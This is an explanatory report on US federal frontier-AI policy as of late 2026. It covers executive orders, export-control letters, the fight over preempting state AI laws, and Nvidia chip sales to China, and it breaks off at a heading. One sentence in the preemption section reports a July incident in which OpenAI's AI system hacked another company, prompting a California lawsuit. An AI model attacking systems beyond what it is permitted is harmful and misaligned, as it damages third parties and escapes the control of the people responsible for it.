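# US federal policy on frontier AI: the government's stance, its capacity to intervene, and who influences the White House and Congress

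## Who in Washington can act on AI, and what counts as influence

The US government makes policy on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, through orders, contracts, export rules and laws. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the strongest of these systems. Most of the policy so far has come from the president rather than Congress, and most of what the government asks of the companies is voluntary.

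A government's stance on frontier AI is what it says and decides about these systems, from leaving companies alone to making them ask permission. Its state capacity is the information, expert staff, money and legal authority it needs to carry out those decisions. Stance and capacity need not match. A president may announce a strict rule that no agency has the engineers to enforce, or may call for a hands-off approach while holding powers that could take a product off the market.

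### The stance up to mid-2025

Federal policy on frontier AI began with voluntary commitments, which the White House under President Joe Biden secured from seven leading AI companies in July 2023 and from eight more, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, that September. The companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Biden's officials called this a "bridge to government action", and on 30 October 2023 he signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A further order that month made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). It told his advisers to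 find and undo agency actions under Biden's order that hindered this policy, and gave them 180 days to write a plan. The AI Action Plan followed on 23 July 2025. The Department of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence* page summarizes its three pillars as faster innovation, AI infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

### What a president can do alone

An executive order is a written directive from the president. It has legal force only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated to him (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*, Congressional Research Service). Orders to the executive branch usually meet this requirement, since the president is directing his own subordinates.

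Trump's renaming of AI is a small example of what a president can and cannot change without Congress. At the end of September 2026, he ordered all federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order covers letters, websites, reports and other "non-statutory documents", and that Trump defined the new term as whatever the US Code already calls artificial intelligence. A federal document about Super Intelligence may therefore concern ordinary software, whereas AI developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. The order did not change the statute. Governor Gavin Newsom told California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted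 that Congress would do the same. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), but only Congress can write one into the Code.

An executive order can also bind private companies if Congress has already granted the power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial supply for national defense. His order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), set an interim reporting threshold of 10^26 computing operations used to train a model, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers of models above the threshold had to report their training plans, who held the weights and how they guarded them, and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a system to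 find its flaws. They did not need permission to train or release a model. Owners of computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second, enough to pass the 10^26 mark in under twelve days at full capacity, had to report those clusters as well. Biden's successor revoked the order less than fifteen months after it was issued, as a president can generally do with any earlier order.

When someone challenges a president's authority, courts often use a framework that Justice Robert Jackson set out in *Youngstown*, the 1952 case over President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act. It is weakest when he acts alone despite Congress's disapproval, according to the National Constitution Center's *Constitution 101 Resources*. Richards notes that challengers can sue the officials who carry out an order.

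The government can also influence AI companies through what it buys. In July 2025 Trump barred federal agencies from using AI models with what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls "ideological biases or social agendas". HSToday reported that federal contracts for language models must now carry clauses that could make vendors pay for violations. Companies with no government customers can ignore such terms, but those that want federal business may find it hard to refuse even a request. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 (the June order) lets developers give the government early access to new models for review. This is voluntary on paper, but TechTarget (2026) suggested it may be less so for firms bidding for contracts. The Pentagon can also take the harsher step of designating a supplier a supply-chain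 risk, which bars it from some or all defense contracts on security grounds. It did this to Anthropic in early 2026.

Export licensing reaches further than procurement because it also binds companies that don't sell to the government. Under a 2018 export control law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that an activity needs a license, which the company must get before proceeding. Commerce has often used these "is informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it was disabling two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the government told it to suspend access by any foreign national, including those living in the United States. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).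 Anthropic cut off every customer to comply.

The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) names the 2018 law as the most likely basis and calls the directive's breadth unprecedented. On that reading, the relevant power covers activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, and it is unclear how well a general-purpose model with unreliable safeguards fits that description. Still, the episode is a reason not to conclude from the administration's deregulatory language that it cannot intervene.

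Finally, the president can act through appointments. In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force. Clayton had gone before a Senate committee in July for the intelligence job, but Trump gave him the task force through a social media post. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal...* (2026).

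### What needs Congress

The government needs a new statute to do anything that existing statutes don't authorize. This includes imposing most new duties on AI companies, setting new penalties for breaking them, setting budgets that last beyond the current year, and preempting state law, which means overriding it with federal law on the same subject.

The White House has acknowledged most openly that it needs Congress when it comes to preempting state AI laws. In the December 2025 order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Trump asked two advisers to draft a legislative recommendation that would preempt conflicting state laws, which suggests that an order alone could not do so. He also tried a narrower route in the same order, telling the Federal Trade Commission's chairman to explain when the existing ban on deceptive business practices already overrides state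 laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. That route depends on how broadly the old statute applies, and courts may disagree with the chairman's interpretation.

Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The offenses it names, such as computer fraud and wire fraud, are all existing crimes. A president can set priorities for prosecutors but cannot create new crimes. Trump also specified in the order that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

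Money is another constraint, and possibly the more important one. Agencies must carry out Trump's June order "subject to the availability of appropriations", which means with whatever money Congress has given them. The order directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI finds. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget. The paper leaves to Congress the larger question of whether some models should have to be tested before release.

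Congress can also investigate. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take over on 3 January 2027, when they will gain the power to compel testimony and documents by subpoena. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects the inquiries that lawmakers are promising, with Nvidia's chip exports and the Commerce Department's part in them near the top. *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (K&L Gates, 2026) counted at least 250 Democratic seats of 435 in the House and at least 54 of 100 in the Senate a week after the election. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes. The new majority can therefore demand answers without the president's consent, but it will still need many Republican votes to pass a law he opposes.

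### The agencies and committees

These are the bodies that come up most often, with their main work on AI:

- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy: its head, the president's science adviser, helps write AI plans and proposals for legislation.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director: coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House and advises on which models deserve early scrutiny.
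- The Commerce Department: houses a small testing center, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which examines models under voluntary agreements with developers.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security: the part of Commerce that handles export licenses, including those for advanced chips.
- The Pentagon: buys AI for the armed forces, sets the terms of those contracts and can exclude a supplier. Trump's officials call it the Department of War.
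- The National Security Agency (NSA): the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, which decides under the June order which models are powerful enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models".
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA): a Homeland Security agency that issues binding security directives to civilian federal agencies and helps hospitals, banks and utilities defend themselves.
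- The House Committee on Energy and Commerce: by its House Committee on Energy and Commerce website, the panel with the broadest jurisdiction of any that writes laws rather than spending bills. Democrats are preparing to take it over, as Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, reported.
- The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation: the Senate's counterpart for technology and communications bills.

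Commerce and the NSA divide the work on frontier AI a little oddly, since a company may spend most of its time with one office while another makes the decision that matters. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from Commerce's standards institute, NIST, describes the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, and gives it unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks. But Trump's June order gave the lead on frontier models to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and only a consulting role to Commerce, and the tests that settle a model's status are classified.

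Federal institutions may also lack the people and equipment to act. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth for the work that the Action Plan assigns to Commerce. The federation was proposing a new laboratory to fill that gap, so it had reason to stress the shortage.

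### Telling influence from coincidence

A person or group has influence on a government decision if the decision would have been different without them. This is hard to prove because nobody can rerun the decision without them. A company may ask for something and get it from a president who already planned to do it.

Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the June order on 21 May 2026, but postponed it, saying that he did not like "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the postponement followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Twelve days later, Trump signed a scaled-back text. Industry pressure may not fully explain the change. The consultancy EY, in an alert to clients, attributed the postponement to concerns from White House officials as well as from companies,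 and Trump had by then spent sixteen months removing rules on AI developers. The calls may have changed the text, or only the date, or given him a reason to do what he already preferred.

One test of influence is whether the decision changed after the contact. The May case meets this test fairly well, since the scheduled signing did not go ahead after the reported calls. That is better evidence than a policy that merely resembles a lobby's wish list. The test works badly for defensive lobbying, because a company that succeeds in keeping things as they are leaves no visible change.

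Who opposed the result also matters. If a group prevailed over other people the president listens to, its pressure probably had some effect. Success is weaker evidence of influence when nobody influential resisted the request. In May some White House officials apparently sided with the industry, which makes it harder to tell whose objection was decisive.

Something other than lobbying may explain a policy outcome. The usual rival explanation is the president's known views, but an approaching election, a court ruling, a security scare or a lack of capacity can also explain it. If officials drop a testing requirement because no agency has the staff to run the tests, the companies that lobbied against it will look more powerful than they were. Accounts from lobbyists and officials also call for some caution, since lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their access and officials have reason to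 deny that anyone swayed them.

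## The attempts to override state AI laws in 2025

Congress had passed no general law on AI by 2025, and state legislatures were starting to legislate instead. They considered more than a thousand AI bills that year, on subjects ranging from fake nude images to biased hiring software, and a handful dealt with frontier models. Many AI companies and investors wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws. They failed in Congress in July and again in December, then got an executive order from Trump. Much the same people asked for much the same thing each time, so their success with Congress and with the president can be compared fairly directly.

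### The moratorium

The first attempt was a clause in Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025. The clause would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on AI models and automated decision systems for ten years, except for general laws that treated AI like any other technology. It included no federal rules to replace the state laws. Some members had apparently not read it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterward that she had not known about the clause and would have voted against the bill if she had, which would have been enough to defeat it.

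The Senate was handling the package under a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on spending or revenue. A plain ban on state AI laws would probably have been excluded, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a funding condition. States that regulated AI would lose access to federal broadband money. He later narrowed the condition to $500 million of new funds.

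Republicans held 53 Senate seats and could lose only three votes, which gave Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee considerable leverage. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and artists' likenesses. However, even an exempted law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and child-safety campaigners argued that this test would make the exemptions meaningless. Blackburn dropped the deal the next day and moved to strike the clause. In the early hours of 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

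Opposition to the clause was weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to strike it, and once Blackburn had withdrawn her support, other supporters had little reason to vote for a clause that was going to fail. It is more informative that its backers could not keep about fifty votes, even though Republicans held the majority and the president badly wanted the bill.

### The defense bill and the leaked order

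In November 2025 House Republican leaders looked for a way to put preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Congress passes this bill nearly every year, so it attracts measures that might not pass alone. Trump publicly backed the idea on 18 November. A week later 36 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose it. They argued that AI poses serious risks, especially to children, and that states must be free to use existing laws and write new ones (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said that his party would look for another bill to put preemption in.

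The White House had drafted an alternative before the defense bill attempt failed, so the executive order Trump signed on 11 December was at most partly a reaction to that defeat. A draft that leaked on 19 November already tied broadband money to state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Draft Executive Order Would Tie Non-Deployment Funding to State AI Regulation* (2025) reported.

### How the December order works

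Since an order cannot repeal a state law, Trump told several agencies to attack state laws indirectly, through courts, grants and existing federal statutes.

The first part of the order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge in court state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations already preempt it, but it also allows any other ground the attorney general finds persuasive. The commerce argument has become harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

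Second, the Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and say which ones the task force should consider. The list had to include at least laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The latter category matters more for frontier AI because the main state laws on frontier models are disclosure laws.

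The third part gave Commerce the same 90 days to issue a notice making the listed states ineligible for some of the funds left in the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 to connect homes that lacked fast internet. The condition covers "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building networks, and applies only as far as federal law allows. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law might keep a grant by promising not to enforce it while the grant lasted.

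Trump also asked the Federal Trade Commission to issue a statement on deceptive practices and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state standards. The FCC had been asking about state AI laws before the order, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opposed that inquiry (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*).

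Trump told his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress that would preserve otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most data center matters, and states' own purchase and use of AI. The administration published a legislative framework in March 2026.

### The lawsuits

The attorney general created the task force on time, in a memo of 9 January 2026, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The memo changed no company's legal duties. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* says that any practical effect would come only after Commerce refers a law, the Justice Department sues, and a court issues an injunction. The referral is not strictly necessary, since the order lets the task force challenge laws that Commerce has not listed, but a judge must still agree.

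The first test was in Colorado, where a state law due to take effect on 30 June 2026 would have required AI developers and the businesses using their systems to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", such as a hiring tool that unfairly rejects applicants of one race. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on 9 April (Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*), and the federal government joined the case about two weeks later. Colorado's law was the only state AI law that Trump had singled out in his order, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

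The Justice Department based its case on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, not on the patchwork of state rules. It argued that Colorado was violating that guarantee both by making companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups and by exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Even if sound, this argument would be of little use against a law that requires developers to publish their safety plans.

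On 27 April a magistrate judge, Cyrus Chung, paused enforcement until the court ruled on xAI's forthcoming request for an injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had jointly asked to suspend the case's deadlines. Chung did not rule that the law was unconstitutional, though some accounts describe the pause as a federal judge blocking it. Weiser, a Democrat, had also promised not to enforce the law until the legislative session was over and his office had written rules, which it had not yet started to do.

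Colorado has since replaced the law, according to PulseAugur's *Colorado's AI Law Blocked by Federal Judge Amid xAI Lawsuit*. The new version takes effect in January 2027 and is narrower, though accounts differ on how much disclosure it requires. AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) links the change to the lawsuit and the federal intervention. The lawsuit and intervention may well have sped up the change, but Colorado's legislators already wanted to revise the law. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) notes that they had failed to agree on a revision in two earlier legislative cycles and a special session. It is therefore hard to say how much the federal intervention contributed.

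In August 2026 the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. It filed a statement of interest, a document giving the government's view of a case (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). The order's protection for child-safety laws does not rule out such a filing, because it limits only what Trump's advisers may propose to Congress, not what the task force may do.

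In both cases the government came in behind a company that was already suing. Companies can also sue without federal help: xAI had challenged a California law on disclosing training data in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). So the task force has added weight to private suits, but it is less clear that it has started fights that nobody else would have. (A second Justice Department task force, which Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, described in November, coordinates enforcement against people who misuse AI and has a different job.)

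### The list and the broadband money

The funding threat has produced less. Commerce's list and its broadband notice were both due in March 2026. Days before the deadline, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs the broadband program, said it needed more time on its guidance for the leftover money. It did not release the notice on state AI laws either. In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators to expect a plan within about two months. At a hearing in June, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, promised guidance "this summer" but said there was "no final decision" on the AI condition, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

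In September the NTIA opened a new round of grants for building networks. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reported that the agency had left other uses of the money to later guidance. Up to $21 billion had still not been distributed by the end of that month, and none of these reports mentions a finished list of onerous state AI laws.

The delay may be partly because the threat is weak. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, told Roth that Congress had passed the broadband law to connect people and "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI." Courts generally expect Congress to state the conditions on federal grants clearly, so a state that lost money would have a serious case, but it cannot easily sue until the agency issues a condition.

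The threat was also politically awkward to use, because rural broadband is popular with the senators whose votes the administration needs for a preemption law. The missing guidance held up money for every state, including those with no AI laws that Trump dislikes. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) reported that two Republicans, Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, joined a letter demanding the guidance.

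### What California and New York require

The two state laws most at stake for frontier AI are California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act. Neither requires companies to get permission before releasing a model.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold Biden had used for general models. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and how they protect their model weights. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They generally have 15 days to report a critical safety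 incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report dangers, and each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

The law was a compromise. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, had based the disclosure rules on advice from experts whom Newsom convened, as Wiener's office explains in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Lawmakers then gave up some safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

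New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, days after Trump's order, so his funding threat evidently did not deter her. The legislature had passed a stricter version in June that would have barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect in 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

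Illinois has followed with a similar law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California was still working out basic questions about SB 53, including which companies it should cover and how much detail the frameworks need. The federal interventions in Colorado and Minnesota concerned discrimination and fake images, so they did not target this group of laws.

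### The arguments for and against preemption

AI investors and companies were the main advocates of preemption, with support from Cruz and from White House advisers led by David Sacks. OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz urged the federal government in 2025 to override state rules. But Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the ten-year moratorium too blunt, and his company later endorsed SB 53.

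Trump's order makes the familiar argument that state-by-state rules create "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which is especially costly for start-ups. The argument is stronger for frontier models, because a developer trains a model once, sells it everywhere, and can't easily build a separate one for each state. The strictest large state may therefore set the rule for the whole country, even though people elsewhere never voted for its legislature. The dangers that frontier laws address, such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, are also mostly national, and the federal government has classified information about them that California lacks.

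The moratorium's opponents included state attorneys general from both parties, many governors (including 17 Republicans who wrote to congressional leaders in June 2025), child-safety groups, and populist conservatives such as Senator Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon. Their best argument was that Congress had no federal standard ready, so the moratorium would have blocked state rules for ten years without replacing them, in a field that changes within months. Bonta's office added that states often receive the first complaints about a harmful product and can act on them sooner.

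Singer and colleagues give another reason to let states proceed. Lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by making companies produce evidence about risks and safeguards, which Congress could later use to write a federal law. If the federal government had frozen state laws in 2025, it would have had less of this evidence.

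The argument that state laws create a patchwork seems weaker for frontier safety than for AI regulation as a whole. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so a company could probably comply with all three using much the same documents, though the states might diverge later. The many state laws on hiring, chatbots and images vary far more. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank usually skeptical of regulation, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point".

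Preemption also might not protect companies from lawsuits by state officials. In November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its AI system hacked another company. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that he used public nuisance law, an old and general doctrine, and wants a court to change how OpenAI does business. A federal law that overrode only AI-specific rules might still allow such suits, and companies may find a nuisance claim harder to plan for than a disclosure rule.

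Much of the disagreement is about what Congress would put in place of the state laws. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework for AI immediately, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). The moratorium never offered preemption in return for real federal duties. The attorneys general's request suggests that such a trade is possible, although asking for federal rules does not mean accepting that they should override state ones.

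### Why the lobby failed in Congress and succeeded with Trump

One explanation is that more people can block a measure in Congress than in the White House. The moratorium's supporters had to keep nearly every Republican senator, while an executive order needs only the president's signature. Blackburn's objection was enough to break the bargain in the Senate, but no governor or attorney general had similar power to stop an executive order from being signed.

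The order's text is decent evidence of who had a say there. Every section that assigns work, from the task force to the draft law, gives a role to the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, which was Sacks's post, and none requires anyone to consult a state.

But Trump probably did not need much persuading. He had made deregulation his AI policy in January 2025, and in his Action Plan that July he told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money. His general direction would probably have been much the same without the lobby, which may have had more effect on the timing and the choice of tools. Trump's open support in November was not enough to get an override through Congress, which suggests that opposition there was strong.

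Trump's order also gave the lobby less than it had sought from Congress. The moratorium would have stopped enforcement of a whole class of state laws on the day it took effect. A year after Trump signed the order, SB 53 was in force and the broadband condition had not yet appeared. The order was politically much easier for Trump to grant than the moratorium was for senators to pass, because the order took nothing away from any state immediately.

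The opponents seem to have influenced the order as well. Trump's instruction to spare child-safety laws in any bill sent to Congress resembles the exemption Blackburn won from Cruz in June. Trump may have favored such an exemption anyway, but his advisers would have known by then that a bill without one had little chance in the Senate.

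## The decision to sell advanced Nvidia chips to China

The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers use to train and run frontier models. The US government has restricted its sales to China since October 2022, because officials feared that the chips would help China catch up in AI and strengthen its military. The Trump administration tightened the restrictions in April 2025, loosened them that summer and again in December, and tightened some of them in November 2026. Trump could make these changes under existing export control law, so people who wanted a different policy had to persuade him or get Congress to overrule him.

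### How a chip export license works

An export license lets a company send a stated quantity of a product to a named buyer for a stated use. The company applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which usually passes the application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. They have 30 days to recommend approving or denying it. Disputes go to committees of more senior officials and can reach the president. A license doesn't oblige anyone to buy, so the government can approve far more chips than are ever delivered.

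The outcome of an export license application depends largely on the review policy for the product and country. Under a "presumption of denial", officials deny applications by default, and few companies apply. Under "case-by-case" review, they judge each application on its merits.

The rules identify restricted chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. From October 2023, exporting a data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China required a license, and applications faced a presumption of denial. Chips with a lower TPP could also need a license if their performance was high relative to their area. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the limits so that it could sell the chip to Chinese customers. The H200 is a much more powerful chip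 from the same generation, Hopper, and the B200 belongs to the next generation, Blackwell.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 0.5 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.3 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 7.5 |

The H200's TPP is nearly seven times the H20's. But TPP ignores memory, and a chip running a finished model often spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. The H20 moves data to and from memory faster than the H100, which the government had banned from China, so it was considerably more useful for running models than its TPP suggests.

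### From the H20 to the H200

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, citing the chip's memory and connection speeds and the risk that it would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use. In mid-July the company announced that officials had promised to grant the licenses.

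In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. The deal was legally doubtful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids charging fees for license applications. It also raised very little money. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it, and Nvidia's H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

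Trump announced the larger concession on 8 December 2025, when he said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and the government would take 25%. He excluded Blackwell chips and the generation after them.

The Commerce Department implemented the decision in January 2026 with a rule that moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies easily, and AMD's MI325X qualifies narrowly, with a TPP of about 20,900. Exporters must also show that US customers will not face a shortage, have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips, and limit shipments of each product to China to half of what they ship to US customers, measured by processing power.

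The government's 25% cut became an import tariff. This is possible because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan and the chips enter the United States before going on to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes this arrangement, which seems designed to avoid the constitutional ban on export taxes.

### What China bought

Companies asked to ship over 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and Commerce approved about 879,000. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 law to make these figures public in November, as AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports. If all the approved chips had been H200s, they would have matched the processing performance of nearly six million H20s.

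The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this raised doubts about whether Commerce had done any serious security review. However, the Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after Commerce had cleared their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Still, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

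Far fewer chips arrived than Commerce had approved. Kessler told Mast's committee in July that there had been "very few" shipments. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Chinese authorities let the first H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but required each company to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each. Another 600,000 were reportedly in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

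Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At roughly $27,000 a chip, that would be about 90,000 H200s, far fewer than the supposed stock in Hong Kong. Some of the stock may have been sold in other quarters, or the estimate of the stock may be too high. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so any chips there have already passed the American controls, and only the Chinese government is keeping them from the mainland.

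On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before and was back in the post by early December.

### The November 2026 rule

The administration also closed a legal gap that had allowed Chinese companies to rent chips they could not buy. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center, anywhere in the world, will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Computing power counts as "significant" at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H200s or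 333 B200s would reach that threshold, a small number for a modern AI data center. Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license.

The rule also extends license requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials fear that buyers there pass chips on to China. Companies headquartered in the US are largely exempt. The rule repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce since May 2025.

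The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely say that someone else wrote their rules. Commerce may have been distancing itself from a policy it disliked, or the White House may have stopped trusting Commerce with the subject after the criticism of the department's H200 licenses.

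### The arguments put to Trump

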